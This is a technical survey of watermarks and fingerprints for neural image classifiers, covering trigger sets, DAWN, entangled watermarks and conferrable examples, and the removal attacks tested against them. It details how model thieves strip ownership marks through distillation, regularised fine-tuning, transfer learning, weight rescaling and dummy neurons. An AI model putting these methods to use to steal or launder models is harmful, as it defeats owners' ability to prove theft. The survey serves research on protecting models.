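Luck could explain the 20% result, but this is unlikely. Only two of the six tests in the table used abstract images, and the chance that at least one of them would reach 20 matches out of 100 by accident is about 0.4%. The even division of images among classes does not distort this calculation, provided the owner assigned the images to classes at random. A model that called every abstract image a frog would match exactly ten. The MNIST figure of 8.6% is not a whole number of images out of 100, so it may be an average over several runs. If the 20% is also an average, luck is even less likely.

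If the excess is real, the ordinary replies carried a little of the mark to the student, which is consistent with the information-theoretic argument in the previous section. The owner could exploit this by using a larger trigger set. If retention stayed at 20% with 400 triggers, the student would match 80, while an unrelated model would match 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. That gap of more than six standard deviations would leave little doubt about the link. But retention might not stay at 20%, and Adi and colleagues warn that a very large trigger set reduces the model's accuracy. Repeating the experiment with new trigger sets would settle whether any of the mark reached the student.

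Chance is harder to define for the text and noise triggers, because their answers are not random. An accurate model that ignores the word TEST will put about a tenth of the marked images in the target class, because a tenth of them belong there. The 8.1% for text is close to that, so the mark has probably gone. The 3.4% for noise is lower than a model that ignored the noise would score, so the noise must have made the model put fewer images in the target class. An unmarked network might react to the noise in the same way, or it might classify noisy images as the target class and look like a copy, so an owner would have to test reference models to find out. For either trigger, though, the fall from nearly 100% leaves an owner with very little evidence of copying.

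Shafieinejad and colleagues also found that surrogates retained less of the watermark when the source model was more accurate. They explain this using the text trigger. The target class has its own tenth of the training images, and the watermarked images add about another tenth, so roughly a fifth of all training images carry that label. A source model that has not learned its task well will predict the class too often on ordinary images too, and the surrogate learns the same bias. They infer that an owner has to choose between an accurate model and a lasting watermark.

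That explanation cannot account for the 20%, because the abstract images were spread over all the classes and create no such imbalance. The finding does affect how far the results generalise. Each source model learned from half the usual data, so it was less accurate than it could have been. Source models trained on all the data might have passed on even less of their watermarks.

### Removing the mark from the weights

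The same study tests a faster attack for someone who has the marked model's weights. The attacker continues training from those weights on images labelled by the marked model, and adds a penalty that shrinks the weights towards zero (regularisation). The penalty discourages the network from memorising exceptions, such as the examples in a trigger set. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so the attacker fine-tunes the network on more images labelled by the marked model.

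On CIFAR-10 this took 20 minutes for the text and noise triggers and 33 for the abstract images, and the result was as accurate as the retrained surrogate. On MNIST it took between 0.59 and 2.1 minutes. Longer training brought the CIFAR-10 surrogates within one percentage point of their sources' accuracy, but took 150, 123 and 190 minutes, which is 0.7 to 1.7 times as long as training the source. The attack is therefore much faster than training the source only if the attacker accepts losing a few percentage points of accuracy.

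This matters for the persistency claim, which limits the remover's time. Retraining takes longer than training the source, so it does not contradict the claim, but the faster attack does, at least at the lower accuracy, because the same 20 minutes would be useless without the marked model. Shafieinejad and colleagues also claim to refute a second version, in which the remover has unlimited time but restricted access to correct labels. Retraining would refute that version, but Adi and colleagues mention it only as another possible definition and do not claim that their watermark satisfies it.

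The faster attack has a design flaw. The experimenters ended the regularisation phase when retention fell to about 10%, but measuring retention requires the secret triggers. Without them, a real attacker would have to guess when to stop, and could stop too early or lose accuracy needlessly. The retraining attack avoids this problem because its stopping rule depends only on training accuracy.

It is also uncertain how much of the watermark survived the faster attack. Shafieinejad and colleagues report at most 1.4% for MNIST and 13% for CIFAR-10, but they are inconsistent about whether such figures mean the whole retention or only the part above chance. If the 13% refers to the abstract images, the stolen model matched 13 of 100 triggers on the first reading and 23 on the second, because 10 matches are expected by chance. About a fifth of unrelated models would match 13 or more, but only about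 one in 10,000 would match 23 or more.

To get around the stopping problem, the study proposes using a second network to predict from a model's weights whether it carries a watermark. The experimenters trained many MNIST models with and without marks, and recorded the first layer's weights and biases and the average activity of each layer. For the text trigger, a small network trained on 294 of these models classified 33 others without error. For the noise trigger, 113 models were enough for perfect classification. The November revision reports a lower average accuracy of 74%, compared with 50% for guessing, which is too unreliable to confirm that a mark has gone.

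Even a perfect detector would be of doubtful use to a thief, because building one takes many accurate models for the same task and the correct labels to train them, which a thief is assumed to lack. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest that a third party could run the detector as a service. This is more plausible, but the third party would still need labelled data for each task.

### From model stealing to distillation

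Shafieinejad and colleagues present their attack as model stealing. Lukas and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, describe it as distillation in their 2020 preprint. This fits their definition, which counts retraining as distillation at temperature 1. They cite the result as confirmation that distillation attacks are "a powerful class of removal attacks against linkability", and use it to argue for a fingerprint designed to survive such attacks.

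The experiments support the narrower claim that an attacker who copies a small image classifier through its final labels can remove most or all of a trigger-set mark. The student was trained without its teacher's confidence scores, which might have carried more information about the triggers. The study doesn't show whether using them would have raised or lowered the 20% retention.

Using the same architecture matters less. An attacker may not know the owner's architecture, and copying into a different one could reduce accuracy somewhat, but there is little reason to think that doing so would preserve more of the watermark.

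The attacker's images also came from the same dataset as the owner's, so they were clean, relevant and evenly spread over the classes. A real attacker may have to use worse images. The revision adds experiments on CIFAR-100, in which the attacker's images overlap with the owner's. These experiments are weaker evidence about an attacker without labels, because the source model mostly outputs the correct labels for its own training images.

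The experiments also used only small networks. Somewhat more than a million parameters was small even in 2019, when the largest version of the language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. According to the preprint, small and medium-sized models are most at risk, and only a sufficiently motivated attacker would distil a model as large as GPT-2. This is a judgement about the resources an attacker would need, and the experiments do not show whether distillation would remove marks from larger models in the same way.

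Removing a watermark does not necessarily remove the link between a derived model and its source. Shafieinejad and colleagues tested only whether the surrogates responded to the triggers. They did not look for inherited errors, which may well have been numerous enough to link the surrogates to their source, so the study is not evidence against the kind of fingerprint that the preprint proposes.

Later work supports the narrower claim. In 2020 *Neural Network Laundering* reported removing watermarks of this type while keeping accuracy above 97% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. In some experiments the attacker had less than 1% as much data as the owner had used for training. The paper judged the watermarks significantly weaker than their designers had claimed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) traced the unfounded claims to two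 common faults in how researchers tested their own schemes: they tried too few known attacks, and they overlooked attackers who adapt to the scheme. Adi and colleagues made the first mistake by relying on fine-tuning.

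## Eleven watermarks tested against the same removal attacks

The designers of early watermarks each tested their own scheme against attacks they chose themselves. In a 2021 comparison, Lukas and colleagues ran one large set of attacks against eleven schemes, using the same datasets and definition of success. The set includes known removal attacks, a few new ones, and standard techniques, such as transfer learning, that researchers had not previously tried as removal attacks.

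### How the comparison worked

The eleven schemes fall into four families:

| Family | Schemes | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Model independent | Adi, Content, Noise, Unrelated | Trains the model on triggers chosen without using it |
| Model dependent | Frontier Stitching, Blackmarks, entangled watermarks | Trains the model on triggers made with its help |
| Parameter encoding | Uchida, DeepMarks, DeepSigns | Writes a message into the weights or internal activations |
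| Active | DAWN | Falsifies some of the model's replies |

The model-independent schemes are the 2018 trigger sets from Adi's group and from IBM. Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks build their triggers from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Only the parameter-encoding schemes require white-box access to the suspect model.

The attacks fall into three families. Input preprocessing alters each incoming image, for example by blurring it, to try to stop a trigger from working. Model modification changes the stolen model's weights, for example by fine-tuning or pruning. Model extraction trains a different model on the source model's outputs. It includes retraining, with the owner's architecture or another, and transfer learning, in which the attacker fine-tunes a public model that was trained for another task.

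The thresholds come from 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This lenient standard favours the owner. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so chance matches are rare, and the threshold for Adi's scheme there was 0.0066. A single match among 100 triggers would have been enough to declare a link, so an attack counted as removing the mark only if it left no matches. A verdict that a mark survived is weaker evidence than a verdict that it was removed. For entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.0518, which required six matches in 100.

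Schemes and attacks both have settings, such as the size of a trigger or a learning rate, and a poor choice could make either side look weak. The comparison therefore treats the choice as a two-player game. For each pair of settings, the attacker's payoff V is zero if the mark survived or the surrogate lost more than five percentage points of accuracy. Otherwise it is the surrogate's accuracy. The owner picks the setting d that limits the damage from the best attack a:

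$$d^* = \arg\min_d \max_a V(d,a)$$

If the best attack yields a surrogate with 93% accuracy against one watermark setting and 90% against another, the owner chooses the second. The scheme still counts as broken, because it is robust only if some setting reduces every attack's payoff to zero. The game assumes both players know all the payoffs. A real attacker would not, because measuring how much of the watermark remains requires the secret triggers.

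For modification attacks, the owner had two thirds of the training images and the attacker had the rest. Extraction needs more data, so in most extraction attacks the attacker received the whole training set without labels, including the images the owner had trained on. Since a source model labels its own training images mostly correctly, the attacker's training was close to ordinary training on the correct labels.

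### Which marks survived

No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the drop was three points for entangled watermarks and at most two for the others.

Preprocessing often lowered retention but rarely removed a mark, although it was enough against Adi's scheme and Noise on CIFAR-10. Modification did better, and extraction was the most effective family. Six schemes (Adi, Content, Unrelated and the three parameter-encoding ones) fell on both datasets to retraining with the owner's architecture, to retraining with a different one, and to transfer learning. For the parameter-encoding schemes this is partly a matter of definition, since the owner's key fits only weights of the original shape. The other five each held out somewhere, according to the comparison's summary table:

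| Scheme | Survived retraining | Survived retraining with another architecture | Survived transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Neither dataset | Neither dataset | ImageNet |
| Frontier Stitching | ImageNet | ImageNet | Neither dataset |
| Blackmarks | Neither dataset | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Entangled watermarks | Both | ImageNet | Neither dataset |
| DAWN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |

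Two of these entries conflict with the paper's text. The text describes Blackmarks as robust against retraining, but the table lists it as removed on both datasets. The text also states that transfer learning removes every mark on CIFAR-10, but the table shows DAWN surviving it. The DAWN entry is probably right, because another passage names a different attack as the only one that removes DAWN on CIFAR-10. No similar passage resolves the Blackmarks conflict, but another extraction attack, in which the attacker adds adversarial examples to the surrogate's training, also removed Blackmarks.

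The retraining attack used the source model's full confidence scores, which the attacker in Shafieinejad and colleagues' work did not have. Even so, too little of Adi's trigger set carried over to the student model for the test to detect it.

Transfer learning followed by label smoothing removed all eleven marks on both datasets. Label smoothing fine-tunes the surrogate on targets that give part of the weight to the predicted label and spread the rest evenly over all classes. An attacker who uses both does not need to know which scheme the owner chose.

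The attacker needs the right kind of images. Lukas and colleagues queried the source models with photographs from Open Images, a large general collection, and trained surrogates from scratch. On CIFAR-10, all the marks survived except those of the parameter-encoding schemes. On ImageNet, the attack failed because the surrogates were not accurate enough to count as useful.

With unlabelled images from the right domain, training a useful surrogate on CIFAR-10 took about 20,000 images by retraining and 5,000 by transfer learning. On ImageNet, both methods took at least 500,000. Training an ImageNet classifier from scratch took about 100 hours on one rented graphics card and cost $43, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. These prices exclude the fees for half a million queries. A thief's main saving is again in labelling, since a person spending five seconds per image would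 need almost 1,800 hours to label ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

### Entangled watermarks

Two of the eleven schemes were designed to survive extraction. The first, entangled watermarks, is meant to stop a network from learning the watermark's triggers separately from its main task. Jia and colleagues found that in a small digit classifier with an ordinary watermark, marked images activated fewer neurons than unmarked images did, and the neurons they activated were different.

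Sharing neurons is not enough to preserve a mark, as they show with a tiny network. Its task is to output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1, for inputs between 0 and 1. The mark is that it also outputs 1 whenever x₂ = −1. With R(z) = max(0, z) and σ the sigmoid function, which exceeds one half for positive numbers, this network does both:

$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big)$$

On ordinary inputs the expression reduces to σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is the task. At x₂ = −1 it reduces to σ(x₁), which gives the marked answer. The neuron R(x₂ + 2) contributes to both. A copy trained on ordinary queries learned roughly σ(0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1), which performs the task almost as well. But at x₂ = −1 the copy's output is at most σ(−0.04), just under one half, so it gives the unmarked answer, because the ordinary queries did not reveal what the shared neuron does there.

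Jia and colleagues therefore make the network represent marked images much as it represents ordinary ones. The owner takes images of one class, adds a small square to each, and labels them as another class. Training then alternates between ordinary images and marked ones, with an extra term, the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N internal representations x with group labels y (here, marked images and real members of the target class), it is

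$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\ y_j=y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

The fraction compares each point's closeness to its own group with its closeness to all points, and T sets how much short distances count. The loss is high when the groups overlap, so the owner trains the network to raise it. An attacker who copies how the network recognises the target class should then copy its response to the square too.

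Jia and colleagues report that stolen copies kept more than 38% of the expected answers on average, compared with less than 10% for the earlier marks they tested. An owner could claim a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and the mark lowered the source model's accuracy by less than 0.81 points on average. The comparison of eleven watermarks partly supports these results. In its summary table, entangled watermarks were the only scheme to survive retraining with the same architecture on both datasets. This attack is close to the one Jia and colleagues designed them to resist. Retraining with a different architecture removed them on CIFAR-10, and transfer learning removed them on both datasets. Lukas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the mark is in the network's low-level features, which a pre-trained surrogate already has and so does not learn again.

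Later measurements on CIFAR-10 differ widely, even though all of them used ResNet-18 for the source model. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that copies retained 41% of entangled triggers, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15% when the attacker saw confidence scores and 0.6% when it saw only top labels. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports over 99% under two other extraction attacks. The groups evidently embedded different marks, since unmarked models gave the expected answer on 17.5% of the triggers in *Class-feature Watermark* and on none of those in *T2S*. Retention under extraction therefore depends heavily on how the owner sets up the scheme.

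### Falsified replies

The data-processing inequality implies that a watermark can reach a distilled student only if it is in the replies. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) marks the replies without changing the model, by adding a component to the service that gives wrong answers to less than 0.5% of queries. An attacker who trains on the replies also trains on the wrong ones, which become the trigger set. At a rate of 0.5%, 50,000 queries would give the owner about 250 triggers.

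The component computes a 256-bit code from each image and a secret key. The service falsifies the reply if the first half of the code, read as a number, is below r × 2¹²⁸, where r is the chosen rate. The second half determines how the service shuffles the highest scores. The same image therefore always gets the same reply, and nobody without the key can predict which replies are false. Each customer's queries lead to a different trigger set, so the mark also identifies the customer who made the copy. Szyller and colleagues call this property "linkability", a different sense of the word from the one used here.

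The DAWN paper reports that the scheme watermarked every surrogate model tested, let owners demonstrate ownership with confidence above 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, and reduced accuracy by 0.03 to 0.5%. In the comparison, DAWN survived ordinary retraining on CIFAR-10 at falsification rates of 1% and 2%, but it did not survive on ImageNet. This is probably because a student trained on over a million images in a thousand classes memorises individual wrong labels less easily than one trained on CIFAR-10.

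Lukas and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against DAWN, called smooth retraining. The attacker queries three slightly different versions of each image and averages the replies. If the service falsifies each reply independently with probability 2%, at least two of the three are false for only

$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

of images. Out of 50,000 images, about 59 would then have mostly false replies, instead of 1,000 with a single query each. DAWN tries to prevent this by recognising similar images and treating them alike, so the calculation applies only where the recognition fails. It evidently failed often enough, since smooth retraining removed the mark on both datasets. *DynaMarks* (2022) points out the same weakness. The attack triples the number of queries, which may matter if the provider charges for each one.

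DAWN also gives false answers to honest customers at the same rate as to thieves, which is hard to accept in a field such as medical diagnosis. It gives no protection if someone steals the weights, because the model itself carries no mark.

### Marks in the weights

A thief who has the weights can defeat most parameter-encoding watermarks without distillation. In Uchida's scheme, the owner averages the filters of one layer into a vector w and multiplies it by a secret matrix X. Positive entries of Xw stand for 1 and the rest for 0, and an extra term in the training loss pushes each entry towards the sign the message requires. The message depends on the exact weights in that layer, which a thief can change without changing the function the network computes.

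Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, exploit this with three changes that leave every output of the network the same:

- Reordering. The attacker shuffles the neurons within a layer and moves their connections with them.
- Rescaling. For any a > 0, R(az) = aR(z), so the attacker can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a and divide its outgoing weights by a.
- Flipping signs. Many networks follow a layer with a normalisation step, γ(x − μ)/σ + β, in which μ and σ are a stored mean and standard deviation. If the attacker reverses the incoming weights, x becomes −x. Reversing μ and γ as well restores the original result.

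Together, reordering, rescaling and sign flips reduced the messages of nine published schemes, including Uchida's and DeepSigns, to almost random bits. The attack needs no data, training or knowledge of the scheme, and accuracy cannot drop because the model still computes the same function. Lukas and colleagues had already tried reordering, which removed DeepSigns but not Uchida's mark, because Uchida's scheme uses an average over filters that does not depend on their order. Their own attack on Uchida's scheme shifts the weights and then repairs the damage by fine-tuning, whereas rescaling and sign flips change the average without damaging the model.

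A follow-up, *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023), adds dummy neurons whose contributions cancel out. The network keeps its function but no longer has the layout that the owner's test requires, and verification of nine schemes again dropped to chance. The paper also describes an algorithm for removing the dummy neurons, which recovers the mark if the defender has the original marked model. An owner would normally have kept that model, so this attack looks less damaging than the first.

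Weight-based marks are thus vulnerable to attacks that take less effort than distillation. But both of these attacks leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so an owner who can query the stolen model will still find every trigger and every inherited error. Distillation can remove marks from the weights and the behaviour at once, but it requires data and training.

### Later watermarks for image classifiers

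Ordinary trigger sets still fail under extraction. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested them on four datasets, using both conventional neural networks and classifiers that represent each input as a very long vector. The surrogates were trained only on the source model's top labels, and in every configuration the rate at which they matched the trigger labels fell to chance.

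Newer schemes do better, but Zhu and colleagues found that some achieve this by damaging the source model. They demonstrate this with a deliberately crude mark, in which the owner trains the model to label unaltered images of one class as another. Surrogates inherit this mark almost perfectly, because the source model also mislabels similar images in ordinary queries. On CIFAR-100, misclassifying an entire class lowers overall accuracy by only about 1%, so the damage barely shows in the usual measure. Lukas and colleagues had noticed the same problem with Content and entangled watermarks, which sometimes made a source model stop recognizing a class.

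Two more serious schemes, margin-based watermarking and MEA-Defender, depended partly on the same effect. Their source models correctly classified only 88% and 95% of their own CIFAR-10 training images, while a normal model gets nearly all of them right. When Zhu and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from the attacker's queries and repeated the extraction, retention fell from 79% to 53% for margin-based watermarking and from 88% to 30% for MEA-Defender. Much of the mark had therefore reached the surrogates through visible errors in ordinary replies. Marked models were also easier to fool. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an attack that changes up to 200 pixels succeeded on 2.4% of images with unmarked models and on 83% with models that had entangled watermarks.

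Zhu and colleagues use triggers whose expected answer is correct, to avoid planting errors in the source model. An image generator produces pictures that people can recognise but classifiers get wrong, and the owner trains the source model to classify them correctly. The owner also trains the model to respond smoothly to small changes in its input and softens its confidence scores, which makes the model easier to imitate. An independent model could match these triggers by being good at hard images, so the test subtracts a suspect model's accuracy on similar images that the source model gets wrong from its accuracy on the triggers. Unmarked models score about zero.

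Mei and colleagues instead rehearse the theft. While training the source model, the owner also trains a simulated surrogate on its outputs, measures how badly that surrogate does on the triggers, and works out how a change in the source model's weights would have improved the result. If θ_T and θ_S are the weights of the source model and the simulated surrogate, one round is

$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{copy}}}{\partial \theta_S}, \qquad \theta_T' = \theta_T - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{mark}}(\theta_S')}{\partial \theta_T} + \alpha \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_T}\right)$$

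The surrogate's new weights depend on the source model's outputs, so the loss on the triggers, L_mark, has a gradient with respect to θ_T even though it measures the surrogate's answers. The factor α protects ordinary accuracy. These are the results of the two schemes, with the accuracy each surrogate lost relative to its source:

| Scheme and what the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Third dataset |
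|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, scores | 88% retained, none lost | 83%, 0.6 points | Imagenette: 68%, 0.4 points |
| Mei and colleagues, scores | 99.9%, 2.7 points | 95%, 4.8 points | Tiny-ImageNet: 94%, 1.6 points |
| Mei and colleagues, top labels | 98%, 7.5 points | 69%, 10.5 points | Tiny-ImageNet: 90%, 13.6 points |
| Mei and colleagues, scores and correct labels | 74%, none lost | 81%, 1.9 points | Not reported |

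These are large improvements on 2021, when a watermark could pass with six matches in 100. The figures for top labels are less impressive because those surrogates lost more than five points of accuracy, so the 2021 comparison would not have counted them as successful copies. We would expect the drop in the last row, since correct labels dilute any watermark signal in the source model's replies.

Retention was often higher when the attacker queried with images from outside the source model's training data. Retention of Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 mark rose from 88% to 97% when the queries came from CIFAR-100, and the surrogate still reached 93% accuracy. Mei and colleagues saw smaller gains with most outside datasets, and *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which describes a watermark that owners can add to an existing model, reports lower retention when the attacker uses the original training images.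 In the 2021 comparison, the attacker had those images in every extraction attack except the one that queried with Open Images. This probably made extraction look somewhat more effective against marks such as entangled watermarks than it would be for an attacker with other images. Shafieinejad and colleagues removed ordinary trigger-set marks using separate images, so the failure of those marks does not depend on the attacker having the training data.

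None of these later groups lists transfer learning from a public model among its main extraction attacks, although that method removed nearly every watermark in 2021. Xiao and colleagues did test an attack that first extracts a copy and then tries to remove its watermark. Their removal method assumes the attacker has a small set of correctly labelled images, 5% of the data on CIFAR-10. It fine-tunes the model on these images and on heavily distorted versions with random labels, which disrupts the regions where triggers tend to lie. It cut watermark retention by 91 points and accuracy by half a point on a source model with entangled watermarks.

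The paper's own watermark gives one label to images from several unrelated classes, and the owner checks whether a suspect model still groups those images together. Unmarked models did so for 7% to 15% of the images, and extracted copies for 81% to 97%. After the removal method was applied, the copies still scored between 65% and 89% across five datasets of images, text and speech. The abstract gives the minimum as 70.15%, but the results include 64.67% for a version of CIFAR with 20 classes.

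## Fingerprints designed to survive distillation, and attacks on them

Natural errors become rarer as models improve, so an owner who wants to recognise copies by their inherited errors needs a way to find more of them. Most researchers have turned to adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks use as triggers. To make one from an image x, one searches for a change r that leads a classifier F to some wrong label y′:

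$$\min_r \; L(F(x+r),\, y') + \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

The loss L is low when the classifier outputs y′. The second term keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools independently trained models. An example that fools every model is useless as a fingerprint, because surrogates and reference models classify it the same way.

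*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) takes its fingerprint from the classification boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where a model's label changes. Points exactly on the boundary change label after the slightest change to the weights, and independent models tend to agree about points far from it, so IPGuard searches for points a short distance away. Finding one for an ImageNet classifier took about 76 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes using a standard method for adversarial examples. The owner sends the points to the suspect model and counts how many labels match the source model's.

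Cao and colleagues found that their IPGuard fingerprint survived fine-tuning, compression and two procedures they call retraining. Those two procedures follow earlier tests by Adi and colleagues, in which the attacker resets only the output layer of the stolen network, so they don't show whether the fingerprint survives when a student starts from fresh weights. Lukas and colleagues tested that on CIFAR-10. Retrained surrogates matched 17.6% of IPGuard's points and reference models matched 16.3%, so distillation had removed nearly all of the difference between them.

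### Conferrable examples

Lukas and colleagues looked for what they call "conferrable" adversarial examples, which transfer only to surrogates. A surrogate learns to match the source model's labels, which sometimes differ from the correct labels that a reference model learns to match. A surrogate's decision boundary should therefore follow the source model's even where that boundary is wrong. Adversarial examples from those regions should get the same wrong answer from a surrogate as from the source model, and a different answer from a reference model.

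To measure this, let Transfer(𝓜, x; t) be the share of models in a set 𝓜 that give input x the label t. With 𝓢 for a set of surrogates and 𝓡 for a set of reference models, the score is

$$\text{Confer}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{R},x;t) = \text{Transfer}(\mathcal{S},x;t)\,\big(1-\text{Transfer}(\mathcal{R},x;t)\big)$$

Suppose the source model calls an altered photograph of a cat a dog, and the owner tries the photograph on 18 surrogates and 18 reference models:

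| Surrogates that answer "dog" | Reference models that answer "dog" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 18 | 0.00 |

The paper's final version (2021) keeps only examples that score at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, one exception disqualifies an example.

Generating the fingerprint takes four steps:

1. The owner trains 18 surrogates on images labelled by the source model, and 18 reference models on the same images with correct labels.
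2. The owner joins these models into an ensemble that averages the class scores of each group and multiplies the surrogates' average by one minus the reference models' average. A softmax then gives a conferrability score for every class.
3. Starting from an ordinary image x₀, an optimiser changes the pixels, each by at most ε, to produce an altered image x′.
4. The owner tests the altered images on the 36 models, discards those with low scores, and records the source model's answers to the rest.

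The optimiser in the third step minimises

$$H\big(1, \max_t M_E(x')_t\big) - H\big(M(x_0), M(x')\big) + H\big(M(x'), \text{Surr}(x')\big)$$

where H is the cross-entropy, M the source model, M_E the ensemble and Surr the surrogates' average. The first term raises the conferrability score of some class, the second moves the source model away from its original answer, and the third keeps the surrogates in agreement with the source.

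Verification is the usual comparison of retention with a threshold.

Examples that work perfectly on the owner's 36 models work less well on others. Lukas and colleagues tested theirs on five new surrogates and five new reference models. At ε = 0.01, surrogates gave the expected answer 85% of the time and reference models 42%, for a mean score of about 0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 0.49. Larger alterations raised these rates to 98% and 75% at ε = 0.15, and the score fell to 0.24. They suggest that a larger ensemble would help, but that would require training more models. The comparison of eleven watermarks gives a training cost of $43 for one ImageNet classifier, so 36 would cost about $1,550. A company selling image recognition could afford that, but a developer who could barely afford to train the source model once could not afford to train 36 models.

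### What changed between the preprint and the final version

The 2020 preprint reported scores that separated surrogates from reference models on two datasets. CINIC extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, and ImageNet32 is ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. On CINIC, every surrogate scored at least 0.91 and no reference model scored more than 0.68. On ImageNet32, the figures were 0.76 and 0.64. A threshold of 0.7 classifies all these models correctly, though on ImageNet32 the margin is only 0.06 on either side. The threshold was chosen after the results were known, so the experiments don't show that an owner could have picked a suitable one beforehand.

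The final version still sets its thresholds from experiments, and they vary with the size of the alteration, from 63% at ε = 0.01 to 87% at ε = 0.1 and above. It also reports the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of surrogates that the test correctly flags against the share of reference models that it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate scores higher than a randomly chosen reference model, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

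In a CIFAR-10 test with ten retrained surrogates and ten reference models, the surrogate scored higher than the reference model in all 100 possible pairs with conferrable examples (AUC 1.0) and in about 63 with IPGuard (AUC 0.63). The result for conferrable examples is good evidence that something distinctive about the source model survives ordinary distillation. It is much weaker evidence about how often an innocent developer would be accused, because a test that wrongly flagged 26% of independent models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten.

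The fingerprint also survived retraining into other architectures, retraining on top labels alone, and three published extraction attacks. It survived when the attacker had correct labels for half of the images, though retention fell as that share rose. Surrogates trained on CINIC images retained more of a CIFAR-10 fingerprint than surrogates trained on CIFAR-10 itself, but were about two points less accurate. Later watermark studies also found that outside images often preserved more of the mark.

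Two attacks removed the fingerprint. One was adversarial training, in which the attacker keeps generating adversarial examples against the network as it trains and trains it to classify them like the unaltered images. Surrogates trained this way from scratch on CIFAR-10 images retained 15% of the fingerprint at ε = 0.025, where the threshold was 75%. Their accuracy was 89.75%, compared with 89.30% for the source model.

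The 2020 preprint missed this because its attacker only fine-tuned an already trained model on adversarial examples. Such a model has already inherited the source model's weaknesses. Fine-tuning corrects the weaknesses the attacker finds, which may not include the owner's secret ones, and probably leaves most of the decision boundary unchanged. A network trained on adversarial examples from the first step can learn the source model's answers on ordinary images without ever acquiring the weaknesses that the fingerprint depends on.

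The 15% is far below the ordinary reference model's score of over 50%. An owner might find such a low score suspicious, but it can't support an accusation, because honest developers also use adversarial training to make their models harder to fool. Their models would presumably score low too.

Transfer learning was the other successful attack. The attacker took a public model trained on ImageNet32 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 images labeled by the source model, reaching 89.59% accuracy. The public model exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suggest that the few further updates it needed were not enough to transfer the fingerprint. The same attack failed with CINIC images. An attacker therefore needed images similar to the provider's own, which are easy to get if they are photographs of animals and vehicles but may be hard to get if they are medical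 scans.

The abstract of the final version describes the fingerprint as "robust against distillation", which is true for ordinary retraining but not for the two successful attacks. Both are also forms of distillation, since they train a student on the source model's answers, and neither is unusual.

### Attacks designed to remove fingerprints

Later researchers built attacks specifically against fingerprints. All three described here need the source model's weights, so they threaten companies whose models have leaked or are distributed in an app, but not companies that only let users query their models.

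*REMOVALNET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from a copy of the source model and changes how it computes its answers while keeping the answers the same. At an inner layer, it searches for activations that are as different as possible from the source model's but still lead to the same label, then trains the copy to produce them. At the output, it mixes each image's scores with those of a very different image, as far as it can without changing the top label. This moves the decision boundary, where fingerprints usually lie. The attacker needs a modest set of images but not their correct labels, because the source model supplies the labels.

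On CIFAR-10, four fingerprinting methods, including IPGuard, detected all ten copies made by fine-tuning, pruning or feature distillation, but none of the ten made by RemovalNet. The RemovalNet copies matched 6% of IPGuard's points when the attacker had some of the original training images and 0.2% when the attacker used CINIC images, both below the 25% threshold. Their accuracy was about three points lower than the source model's. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.1% in the source model to 69.4% in the copies. RemovalNet used 50% to 85% less computation than an extraction attack with similar accuracy.

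In these experiments, Yao and colleagues start their distilled copies from the source model's own weights, so their distillation baseline resembles fine-tuning. This explains why the copies still matched 88.5% of IPGuard's points on CIFAR-10, while Lukas and colleagues measured 17.6%. The higher figure doesn't show that IPGuard survives distillation into a new network.

The thresholds in this study also favour the attacker. Yao and colleagues describe each one as the most extreme score among reference models, but the reference models they list score far lower. For gender recognition from photographs of faces, the threshold was 41%, while the reference models matched about 4% of IPGuard's points. RemovalNet greatly weakened the link to the source model but did not always erase it. Its copies matched 25% to 30% of the points, and an owner using a threshold of 15% would probably have caught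 many of them.

Zong, Chow and colleagues, in *IPRemover* (2024), consider an attacker who has the weights but no images at all. The attacker first trains many small image generators. Each learns to produce pictures that the source model assigns to chosen classes, and that produce the same average activity in its layers as the original training images did. The attacker then trains a new network from scratch on these pictures. Finally, the new network learns from the source model's scores v, but only in diluted form:

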